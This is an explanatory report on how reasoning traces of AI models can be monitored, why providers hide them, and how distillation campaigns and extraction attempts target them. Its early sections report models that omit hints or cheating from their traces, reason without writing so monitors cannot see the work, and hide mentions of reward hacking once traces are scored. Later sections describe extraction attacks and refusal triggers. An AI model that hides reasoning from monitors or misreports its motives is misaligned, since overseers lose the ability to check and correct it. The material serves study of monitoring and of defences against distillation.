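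This weakens the most important part of the case for relying on traces. The experiments by Emmons and colleagues showed that models in 2025 had trouble hiding work that they could not do without writing it out, but which tasks require writing depends on the model. Without writing, the earlier models could not solve a problem that takes a student 20 minutes, so their traces would have had to contain some of the working. GPT-6 Astra can apparently solve such a problem with no trace. The figures are for mathematics, and the limit may be different for medical diagnosis or planning.

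Part of the increase seems to come from general improvement. OpenAI's November study found that models reason better without writing when their base model (the version produced by initial training on large amounts of text) has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources and finds a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without writing. A likely reason is that a better base model gets more done in the computation for each token. If so, developers who want to preserve monitorability would have to leave traces alone and also either stop improving the base model or find some way to compensate.

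Changes to a model's design can have the same effect. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carries a TechCrunch report that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Such a model passes its numbers through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token, so it can take more sequential steps without writing anything. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, worried that developers would scale this up until almost none of a model's reasoning was visible. Astra appears to make only limited use of the technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor traces was a core goal of the company's research.

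OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in its general ability, not to recurrent depth or pressure on its traces. Some critics think the drop is too large for that to explain. The November study does not settle what caused Astra's drop, but it confirms that some design changes improve unwritten reasoning.

One result from Astra's system card supports the older argument. OpenAI gave the model extra mathematics problems to solve secretly while it worked on something else, and chose problems it could not solve without writing. A monitor looking for unrelated mathematics detected them every time. Written reasoning therefore still revealed the hidden work when the task was hard enough. However, the monitor knew what to look for, and mathematics is easier to recognise than a bias or a motive.

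In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, AISI judges that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some have weakened faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and safety organisations, had called the readable trace a new and fragile opportunity, and AISI's findings support their description of it as fragile.

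Users cannot measure most of this for themselves, so they depend on what developers publish. OpenAI said in March that it would report controllability in the system cards of its future models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers also report an indicator for each of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm. A weak monitor, for example, can miss it even when the evidence is in the trace. When several indicators show trouble, the developer can use the earliest broken condition to identify where monitoring first failed.

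### Signs for and against relying on a trace

These signs apply to someone who has the full trace, not a summary of it. They favour relying on the trace when:

- **The task takes more working than the model can do unwritten.** Gemini 2.5 Pro could not disguise its reasoning on hard science questions without help, and a monitor found every extra problem that GPT-6 Astra had to write out.
- **The reader wants to know what the model worked on.** The experiments in which traces did well mostly asked about steps and topics, not about what swayed the answer.
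- **The trace is long.** OpenAI's models were more monitorable when they reasoned for longer, and AISI found that models struggle to keep something out of a very long trace.
- **The developer has kept the trace out of the scoring.** In Google's comparison run, where the trace did not affect the score, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

They count against it when:

- **The suspected influence takes no work to use.** Models left out the patient's sex even when they needed a trace to reach the diagnosis, and they often leave out planted hints.
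- **The model could have answered without writing.** For GPT-6 Astra, that includes mathematics problems that would take a good student about 40 minutes.
- **The written steps do not lead to the answer.** The model that wrote 16 and then used 13 must have done part of the calculation elsewhere.
- **The reader is relying on what the trace leaves out.** After Google's model had trained with its traces scored, more than a third of its cheating went unmentioned.
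- **The evidence that traces are reliable comes from an older model.** Controllability rose from 1.7% to 60.9% between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra.

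## Why providers hide raw reasoning and decline requests to repeat it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't show customers the full reasoning trace of their strongest models, so customers can check few of these signs. Anthropic and Google used to show it. The reasons companies give have also changed, from a mix of monitoring, competition and user experience in 2024 to mainly distillation in 2026.

### How the practice began

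OpenAI hid the raw traces of its first reasoning model, o1, when it released a preview in September 2024. It said it hoped to monitor traces for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. For that to work, it could not train the traces to follow its policies or to please users, and it did not want to show the public traces that lacked this training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. The announcement included a few complete traces, but users of the model got only summaries, and OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages.

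Within days, some ChatGPT users who asked o1 about its reasoning received emails telling them to stop and warning that they could lose access to the model after further violations. The technology site Ars Technica reported that, according to some of these users, including the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough to trigger a warning.

Other companies were more open at first. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, showed the whole trace in its app, and allowed anyone to train other models on the output. A month later, Anthropic showed users the trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said this would help people trust the answers and researchers study the model. But it called the feature a research preview and warned that people might use the trace to find ways around Claude's safeguards. Google showed the raw thoughts of its early reasoning models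 in AI Studio, its website for developers.

In May 2025, Google replaced its models' raw thoughts with summaries, and developers complained that they had relied on the originals to find out why a prompt had failed. Also in May, Anthropic released Claude 4 and began using a smaller model to condense long reasoning traces. It said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need this, and that customers who wanted the originals could ask its sales team. The rest were shown in full. Anthropic's recent models show customers a summary at most.

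A company cannot hide an open-weight model's reasoning trace from the people who run the model. OpenAI accepted this when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. They are weaker than its best models, whose traces it still withholds.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation is an ordinary training method in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and some sell tools that let customers do the same. In *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities from its outputs, often in breach of the developer's terms.

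In outline, distillation works like this:

1. The developer gathers prompts in an area where the student should improve, such as mathematics or programming.
2. The teacher responds to them, and the developer saves its outputs.
3. The developer throws out the wrong and badly written ones.
4. Training adjusts the student so that it gives the saved text a higher probability.
5. The student practises on problems with checkable answers, and training rewards the attempts that succeed.

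*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why imitation and practice reinforce each other. A student model that has imitated good solutions can solve more of the practice problems, so it has more successes to learn from.

A trace is more useful for imitation than an answer alone. Suppose the saved output for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is just "21". Training measures the student's error on a saved text like this:

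error = −ln(p₁) − ln(p₂) − … − ln(pₙ)

Each p is the probability the student assigned to one token, given the text before it. If "21" is a single token and the student assigned it a probability of 2%, the error is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. Training can reduce that error just by making "21" more likely after this question, which would not help the student with any other pair of numbers.

If the saved text also includes the three divisions that lead to 21, the error has a term for every token in them. Training then corrects the student at each step it would have gotten wrong, and each step is small enough to complete in a few tokens. The same steps work for any two numbers. A long trace may also include what a finished answer leaves out, such as how the teacher chose a method or noticed that one was failing.

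DeepSeek's work on R1 shows how effective training on another model's outputs can be. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of which included reasoning. One of these, based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. The same Qwen model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone.

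A summary leaves out most of the reasoning steps, so a student model should learn less from it. OpenAI has tested this with student models trained on coding and defensive security tasks. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, after imitation and a small amount of reinforcement learning, the students that learned from exact traces outperformed those that learned from high-level summaries. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but it is what one would expect from distillation. It is also the most direct support for showing customers a summary and withholding the original.

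### The campaigns of 2026

All three companies argue that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced abilities, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies had already described large campaigns against their own models.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic made the attributions with high confidence, based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. The 16 million total is not a count of reasoning traces, because MiniMax,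 which accounts for most of it, targeted Claude's coding and tool use. DeepSeek and Moonshot also targeted its reasoning.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It concludes that each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used for the imitation stage of R1. That holds only if the three companies took equal shares. The comparison is fair for MiniMax, but DeepSeek had about 1% of the exchanges, or roughly 1 billion to 4 billion tokens if they were of typical length.

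Anthropic's later figures were much larger. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, from May to July 2026, to Alibaba.

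OpenAI disclosed a smaller campaign aimed specifically at reasoning traces. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but published no evidence for this and was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Google has also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces, but did not say who was responsible.

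The US government has sided with the providers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, along with the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. The agencies date the activity to at least late 2024 and call distillation the core of the named companies' strategy. Some of their details are inconsistent. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until the end of September 2025.

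Three competing companies have each reported distillation attempts, so the attempts are well supported, but it is much less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects when Anthropic made its first accusations, focused on this question. CNAS considers the evidence strong enough for governments to act, and argues that firms in such a competitive market probably wouldn't put so much effort into something that didn't help them. It also explains that nobody has measured the benefit directly because that would require training a Chinese company's model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science, where distillation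 may be easiest, but their developers may simply have worked harder on those areas.

Distillation is a convincing commercial reason for hiding traces, even without a precise figure, because a company that has spent heavily to train a model will not want to give competitors the most useful text for copying it.

### Copying the abilities without the safeguards

The companies also present distillation as a danger to the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that other companies can build models close to the strongest ones and release them without comparable safeguards, which could lead to serious harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It accuses Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), for example, of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models.

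Some of a provider's safeguards cannot pass to a student model. Anthropic runs separate programs that check requests to Claude, and it bans accounts that break its rules, but neither protection is in the text the student learns from. The student might pick up the teacher's habit of refusing dangerous requests if that text contained enough refusals, but a developer who mainly wants the teacher's abilities has little reason to include refusals.

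Academic researchers see the same risk. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe how outsiders who collect a model's traces can bypass its guardrails and copy its abilities. They work on a different defence, where the provider still shows the trace but alters it so that a model trained on it learns less. Users would then see an altered record of how the model reached its answer.

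A student model can also learn dangerous skills from finished answers, so the safety argument applies to distillation by any route. To justify hiding traces in particular, a company has to show that traces add something important. OpenAI's comparison of traces with summaries provides some evidence that they do, since it included security tasks. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. The argument is weaker for a trace about a rejected loan, which would teach a student model little about attacking computers but might still improve the model's general reasoning.

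Outsiders also can't easily tell how much safety contributes to the decision, because hiding the reasoning trace also protects the companies' business. They would learn more about the companies' motives from a case in which safety favoured showing the trace and business interests favoured hiding it. Monitoring an AI agent at work may be such a case. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the tokens in the trace and need to see them, because the trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

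### Harmful text, private text and pressure on the trace

A model's reasoning trace may contain dangerous material even when the model declines the request. For example, it might work through the chemistry of a poison before refusing to give the recipe. When Anthropic still showed Claude's traces, it encrypted the passages that its safety systems flagged. Harmful content is therefore a good reason to filter some traces, but not to hide all of them.

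Privacy is a newer argument for hiding reasoning. Anthropic points out that the encrypted trace in a saved conversation can contain private information the customer can't see, so someone might share the conversation without realising what it contains. Several of the newest Claude models therefore accept a trace only from the account that created it or a linked one, which also makes distillation harder. This protects customers from other people, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't see traces of their own conversations. The argument for hiding traces is stronger when a business runs a chatbot for the public, since a trace might quote the business's confidential instructions to the model.

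OpenAI's original argument about monitoring is still persuasive. If customers could read the raw reasoning and complained about rude, confused or alarming passages, a company would be tempted to train the model not to produce them, with the risk that Baker and colleagues found.

A company could also avoid this by showing the unpolished trace with a warning and not trying to improve it. Anthropic did something similar with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose trace it had not given the usual training in Claude's character. Hiding the trace isn't enough on its own, as OpenAI discovered when its systems accidentally scored some traces. Customers still have to trust the company not to shape the hidden text.

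Readability is the weakest reason for hiding raw reasoning. Few people want to read tens of thousands of tokens of it, and a good summary is more useful to most readers. That explains why a company would offer a summary, but not why it would withhold the original, which it could put behind a button.

### Anthropic's reasoning-extraction refusal

Encrypting a reasoning trace gives little protection if the model will copy the trace into its reply, which the customer receives as readable text. The trace is in the model's context as it writes the reply, and both are made of the same kind of tokens, so the model can copy it. A distiller can then train on the copy instead of the original. Providers that hide the trace therefore also have to deal with requests to repeat it.

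Anthropic openly declines such requests, and since it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 it has had a refusal category for them called "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines this as any request that "asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the response text". The category applies whether someone asks for the reasoning word for word or in a set format, and it includes requests in standing instructions that a developer wrote and the user never sees. Customers can still ask for an ordinary explanation, such as a short account of the answer, the evidence behind it or a summary of what the model did.

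A classifier, a separate program that checks for requests in several restricted categories, makes the decision. If it declines a request before the model has written anything, the developer receives a normal response that has no text but includes a refusal code and the name of the category. For some other categories, Anthropic can pass the declined request to a different Claude model. For requests to repeat reasoning, it recommends no substitute model and tells developers to change the prompt, presumably to protect the other models' reasoning too.

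When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said users would be able to see its interventions against distillation, unlike some others it was introducing (quoted in Willison, 2026). The three US agencies, however, recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A customer mistaken for a distiller would then get a worse answer without knowing it.

Anthropic also charges for these refusals. It doesn't normally bill for requests it declines before the model produces any output, but it does when the refusal is for reasoning extraction, biological harm or help with building competing AI models. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If refusals were free, someone with thousands of accounts could keep trying new prompts and pay only for the ones that worked. With billing, a distiller who sends a million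 400-token prompts pays for 400 million tokens even if Anthropic declines them all, while someone who triggers a single refusal with a prompt of that length pays for only 400 tokens.

The charge could still add up for an honest business whose standing instructions tell Claude to include its reasoning in every reply. The business may pay for an empty response each time until somebody notices and changes the instructions.

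As of September 2026, Anthropic says it bills only in categories where it measured few false positives, which are requests that the classifier puts in a category by mistake. This doesn't show that few innocent requests are refused, because the category for requests to repeat reasoning depends on what a request asks for, not on its purpose. If a loan officer asks Claude to repeat its full reasoning in order to check a decision, the request belongs in that category, and refusing it would be correct by Anthropic's definition.

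### What OpenAI and Google say about such requests

OpenAI calls the hidden trace "protected reasoning" and treats attempts to extract it as a security issue. In its statement about the July campaign, which Johnson quotes, the company said that coordinated, large-scale reproduction of this reasoning violated its terms of service. The statement leaves open how OpenAI would treat a single curious user. In 2025, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, listed the hidden chain of thought as privileged information that a model should not reveal, so a model may decline even a casual request. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, went further, warning in its documentation that trying to extract the raw reasoning by any route other than the official summary could lead to suspension.

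OpenAI has also added software that checks some of a model's output for leaked reasoning before the customer receives it. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's newest model reveals protected reasoning far less often in the company's own tests.

Google relies on broader rules. Its terms prohibit developers who use Gemini from building competing models with the service and from trying to extract or replicate any part of it. Google offers thought summaries to developers who want to know how Gemini reasoned.

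### Doubtful faithfulness is not the stated reason

Traces often leave out what influenced an answer, but Anthropic does not give the risk of misleading people as a reason for declining requests to repeat the reasoning. Its policy would make little sense if that were the reason, because the explanations it invites customers to ask for instead are new text that the model writes after the answer, and they are no more certain to be faithful than the trace. Anthropic also chose to show Claude's trace for the first time in 2025 even though it warned that the text might not reflect what was really happening inside the model.

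A competitor training a model on another model's reasoning traces has little need for those traces to be faithful. If a model recognises an answer at once and then writes out a sound derivation that it did not use, the competitor's model can still learn the derivation, even though the trace is misleading evidence of how the original model reached its answer. A company would therefore still have a reason to hide its model's traces if they were proven unfaithful, and users cannot infer from a refusal to repeat a trace whether the trace was faithful.

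## What hiding the reasoning achieves and what it costs

Hiding a reasoning trace protects a company only if competitors learn much less from what customers can still see than from the trace itself. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this difference and on how much reasoning still leaks. The figures are reasonable evidence that the restrictions work as intended, though both companies were measuring their own defences.

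### What a student model loses without the full trace

On 12 October, Anthropic reported results for student models trained on reasoning by Claude Opus 4.8. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. According to 许's Chinese news report on the announcement, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries failed 141 problems, 44% more than the other student's 98.

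The gap of 8.6 percentage points is probably real. With 500 problems, the random choice of test problems would typically change the difference by less than 3 points. But training the same student twice can also produce different scores, and we can't tell from two scores how large that variation is.

The scores also aren't enough to tell how much the student learned from the summaries, because that depends on its score before training. If it started at 65%, the full traces added 15.4 points and the summaries 6.8, so withholding the traces removed more than half of the benefit. If it started at 30%, the full traces added 50.4 points and the summaries 41.8, so a distiller with only summaries would still get about five-sixths of the benefit. In either case, the student trained on summaries reached 71.8%, which is a good score, so a company that shows summaries still gives competitors something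 useful.

OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with summaries found a difference in the same direction, and a small amount of reinforcement learning did not erase it. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that later training can close much of the gap for a student model that never saw the full trace. *The Distillation Game* (2026) also warns against assuming that summaries alone remove the risk.

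Both companies tested mainly programming and security work. Their results are reasonable evidence that full traces help a student with long technical tasks, but weaker evidence about biology, where Anthropic also fears misuse.

### How much reasoning still gets out

Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. According to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives only the upper end of that range, "up to 99%", in its headline. A distiller still gets ten times as much data after a 90% cut as after a 99% cut.

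As the Frontier Model Forum points out, a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain and partly on the computing power available to train the student. Cutting the data by 90% therefore doesn't mean the student learns 90% less. A distiller who had been collecting 20 million traces would still get 2 million after a 90% cut, which is more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its small models. A 99% cut would leave only 200,000.

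The estimate also depends on Anthropic recognising distillers. It would miss any who disguise themselves as ordinary customers, and stronger defences give distillers a reason to do so.

The estimate also doesn't show how much each defence contributes to the reduction. 许 describes three layers. Anthropic restricts which models and accounts can use an encrypted trace, runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and deters repeated attempts with charges and tighter usage limits. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. Ordinary users are most likely to notice the refusals, which may account for most of the reduction or only a little of it.

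OpenAI attacked its own models in a test and counted how often the attacks recovered protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation. O'Shei reports that the success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had been hiding traces for two years when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, yet 54.0% of the attacks in this test still worked on that model. Leaving the trace out of what customers see was evidently not enough. The 0.2% is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, but it can't be used to predict how well the model will resist a new kind of attack, and the campaign OpenAI disrupted in July had used a new kind.

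Anthropic warns that distillers blocked by one company will turn to less well-protected models unless other developers, and the platforms that host their models, build defences too.

### How much distillation matters to rivals

If rivals gained little from distillation, even a perfect defence against it would make little difference to competition. When Anthropic made its first accusations in February 2026, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo 3 models, wrote in Interconnects that the company was right to be concerned. However, he did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities.

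Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team had made them without the knowledge of most of the company's other researchers. But he thought the 150 to 400 billion tokens he attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot AI could meaningfully improve a model. The examples used to teach Olmo 3 by imitation came to about 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as many would be reasonable.

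Quantity is only a crude guide to the benefit, though. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, and that working out how to use those outputs is a research problem. A company can make a large jump by distilling a skill it has not yet built its own training methods for, but it gains less if it already has them.

Lambert's main reason for doubt was reinforcement learning, where the model being trained has to produce its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power. Examples bought from Claude can give a distiller's model a good start but can't replace this practice. Lambert therefore expected limits on chip sales to slow Chinese companies far more than limits on distillation would, and he thought limits on distillation were almost impossible to enforce fully.

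He also suggests that the companies would distil anyway because they have trouble getting enough chips, and paying for another company's model is one of the few other ways to get more computing power. CNAS lists distillation as one of three routes for catching up, alongside industrial espionage and closing the gap in computing power, but treats it as a more serious threat than Lambert does.

Anthropic later reported much larger campaigns, totalling nearly 200 million exchanges. At Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would contain 2 to 5 trillion tokens, at least a hundred times the Olmo 3 collection. That makes it harder to believe the benefit was negligible, but it doesn't address his point about reinforcement learning. Hiding traces probably makes catching up slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown that it adds months to the time a competitor needs, or that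 it has kept a dangerous ability out of a rival's model.

### What developers lose

The most obvious drawback of hiding the reasoning is that users lose a record of it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, patrick (2026), a developer who blogs about mobile security, describes looking for Claude's reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves on the user's computer. The logs had a place for the reasoning, but it held only an encrypted string of about 600 characters. The text that Claude Code displays as thinking is a summary. Patrick warns that developers should know this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

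The post's title overstates the problem, because a summary is not a fake and Anthropic's documentation calls it a summary. Patrick also describes the hidden text as the reasoning that drove the agent's behaviour, but even a full trace may not show that. A trace would still help a developer whose agent has deleted the wrong folder, because it might show that the agent had misread an instruction. A log of the agent's actions would show only the deletion.

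Some developers also have to rebuild their software. On Anthropic's newest models, a saved trace stays valid only if everything before it in the conversation is unchanged. If an app puts today's date in Claude's standing instructions, continuing a conversation the next day changes the date and invalidates every saved trace in it. Anthropic then either returns an error or removes the traces and continues, depending on what the developer chose. Apps that shorten old material to save money, or change the list of tools Claude can use, have the same problem.

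Anthropic says nothing changes for developers who use its apps and agent software, or whose code only adds to the end of a conversation. Other developers can find the fault hard to trace, because Anthropic enforces the rule by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026. A developer with an older account may see no errors when testing an app, while customers with newer accounts get them.

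Losing the saved traces can also make later explanations worse. If an app switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to an earlier model, the earlier model can't read Fable's traces and continues without them. This happens without notice unless the developer has asked for one. A user who then asks about a previous answer will get an explanation from a model that did not write the answer and has no access to the reasoning behind it. Editing an earlier message in OpenAI's system has a similar effect, because the system drops the reasoning that followed that message.

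### Legitimate requests that the classifier declines

许 reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifier. If this is the share of innocent requests it blocks by mistake, a business that sends 100,000 innocent requests a day could lose fewer than 100 of them. That is a low rate for a safety filter, but the business still pays for the blocked requests because Anthropic resumed charging for them on 24 September.

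The rate leaves out innocent requests that Anthropic's definition covers, such as the loan officer's. A common case is a template that has the model fill in a "reasoning" field and an "answer" field. Developers used such templates for years to make older models work through a problem before answering. Anthropic now lists a reasoning field among the usual causes of these refusals, though the developer may only have copied an old template. Software that sends the same template thousands of times a day might also look like someone repeatedly trying to extract reasoning, and run into the tighter limits.

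Anthropic has acknowledged most of these drawbacks. It accepts that some developers must update their software, that the classifier makes occasional mistakes, and that charging for blocked requests affects legitimate users whose requests are close to what the classifier blocks. It replies that it has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by refusing distillers' business. It adds that doing nothing would be easier, because distillers are paying customers.

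The lost revenue suggests that Anthropic takes the threat seriously, but a business may also turn away a customer for using its product to build a competing one.

### What researchers and auditors lose

Outsiders cannot run most tests that involve changing a model's reasoning on the strongest commercial models, because they don't have access to the trace. They can still plant a hint in the question and see whether the reply mentions it. If it doesn't, as happened with GPT-5.5, they cannot find out whether the trace did.

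Lambert recalls that some prominent early research on reasoning used traces from Google's Gemini, and that Google then hid those traces. Researchers can still study open-weight models, but their findings may not apply to the models most people use. Even findings from a company's previous model can be out of date, because models' ability to control their traces has grown quickly.

How much an auditor loses when the reasoning is hidden depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model penalises certain postcodes loses little, because they can change the postcode and compare the results without seeing the reasoning. The loss is much greater if they want to know how an agent came to send a payment to the wrong account, because that question is about the steps of a long task.

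### Ways to share more

Companies usually compromise between publishing traces and hiding them by showing summaries, which give most readers a rough idea of what a model worked on. But customers can't compare a summary with the original trace, which limits its value as evidence. If a model writes in its trace that a professor's opinion decided the answer, the model that summarizes the trace may leave that out as a minor detail. Companies could measure how often this happens by planting hints, finding traces where the model says it used one, and checking whether the summaries include that. They could publish the rate without revealing any traces.

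Providers could give vetted researchers access to the full text of the reasoning. A similar arrangement exists for customers. In June 2026, patrick understood Anthropic's documentation to say that full traces required an enterprise agreement. But such agreements mostly go to large customers, and an independent researcher is unlikely to be one. Government testers are better placed, since the UK AI Security Institute has measured how well recent models keep things out of their reasoning, which presumably required access to it.

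Under such a scheme, a modest quota of traces would allow useful research but give a distiller little. A researcher would need about 3,500 traces to repeat Young's main hint experiment on one model, while DeepSeek used more than 200 times as many examples to train its small models. For tests that need many more runs, such as measuring the effect of every step in a trace, the company could run the test itself and return only the results. The main drawback is that the company would decide who gets access, and it might prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

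Another proposal is to show everyone a trace but alter it so that other models learn less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the model is writing. Before the model draws a token, their method gives every possible one a score:

score = ln(probability of the token) ÷ τ + λ × (estimated harm to a student)

The model is then more likely to write tokens with higher scores. τ sets how random the choice is, and λ sets how much weight the harm gets. To estimate the harm, the researchers use a small model as a stand-in for the student, and a copy of it that they have altered slightly to do worse at a task such as mathematics. A token's score goes up if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the original does. The trace is still mostly made of tokens the model might have written anyway, but tokens that would make a student worse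 appear more often.

In the paper's main example, the teacher scored 72% on MMLU, and a student that learned from its ordinary traces scored 52%. Altering the traces lowered the student's score to as low as 40%, while the teacher's accuracy fell by 4%. Making the teacher's writing more random, with the same loss of accuracy, left the student at about 52%. The method also worked when the stand-in and the real student came from different model families, which matters because a company won't know what model a distiller is training. But the models were small: the student had about 3 billion parameters and the teacher 7 billion.

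This protection would give customers slightly worse answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) argues that existing methods reduce quality too much to be practical. It proposes having another model rewrite the trace afterwards. The rewriting can also leave a mark in any student model that learns from the trace, which the company could later use to show where the student's training data came from.

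Both methods give the reader a less faithful account. When the method changes tokens as the model writes, the answer does depend on the altered trace, but the reader can't tell from the trace that some steps are there because they would mislead a student model. When another model rewrites the trace afterwards, the reader sees text that the first model never used, so inserting a mistake into that text and checking whether the answer changes would reveal nothing about how the first model reached its original answer.

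Altered reasoning traces are worse for honest readers when the alterations are harder to detect. Hartman and colleagues design theirs to be hard to detect because a distiller who can spot altered traces can discard them. A doctor or an auditor could not spot them either, and might rely on a step that was added to spoil someone else's training. If the reasoning field were empty, they would at least know that the reasoning was missing.

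## Asking for an explanation that a provider will give, and checking it

A user who can't see a model's reasoning trace can still ask it to explain an answer, and providers allow most such requests if they are worded properly. In a hypothetical case, a firm uses Claude to compare each incoming invoice with earlier ones from the same supplier and mark it "duplicate" or "clear". Claude marks invoice 4471 as a duplicate of invoice 4388, and the firm holds the payment.

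### What the account is for

To decide whether to pay, the accounts clerk needs a justification, meaning facts about the two invoices that show whether they bill for the same thing. How Claude reached its verdict doesn't affect whether the firm owes the money.

The firm's auditor wants to know whether Claude really searched the supplier's earlier invoices and how many it opened. The best record of what Claude did is the log that the firm's own software keeps.

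The supplier has had several payments held and asks what in its invoices causes this. However the firm words the question to Claude, it can't accept the explanation untested, because models often misreport why they gave an answer. The firm can treat Claude's stated reasons as a guess and test the guess by changing the invoices.

### Wordings that lead to a refusal

Suppose the firm's first prompt ends like this: *Before you decide, write out your full reasoning in a "reasoning" field. Then put "duplicate" or "clear" in a "verdict" field.*

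Recent Claude models would probably decline the request, because a competitor could train a model on reasoning that Claude copies into its replies. Anthropic lists four common causes of these refusals. The table shows how these causes and Anthropic's suggested alternatives apply to the invoices.

| Common cause of a refusal | Example | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| A thinking, reasoning or scratchpad section to fill in before the answer | "Start with a section headed Thinking." | The reasoning summary, which arrives separately from the reply |
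| A reasoning, thinking or trace field in structured output or in the input to a tool | "Return a reasoning field and a verdict field." | "Return a verdict field and an evidence field with the entries that match." |
| Private notes or a running log of the reasoning | "Keep a log of your thoughts as you compare invoices." | "List the searches you ran and the invoices you opened." |
| Reasoning word for word or in full | "Give me your complete reasoning." | "Explain in two sentences why this is a duplicate." |

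The wording can appear in the standing instructions, in the description of a tool Claude can use, or in a skill, which is a file of instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A clerk who asks an ordinary question may therefore get a refusal because of a line a developer wrote a year ago.

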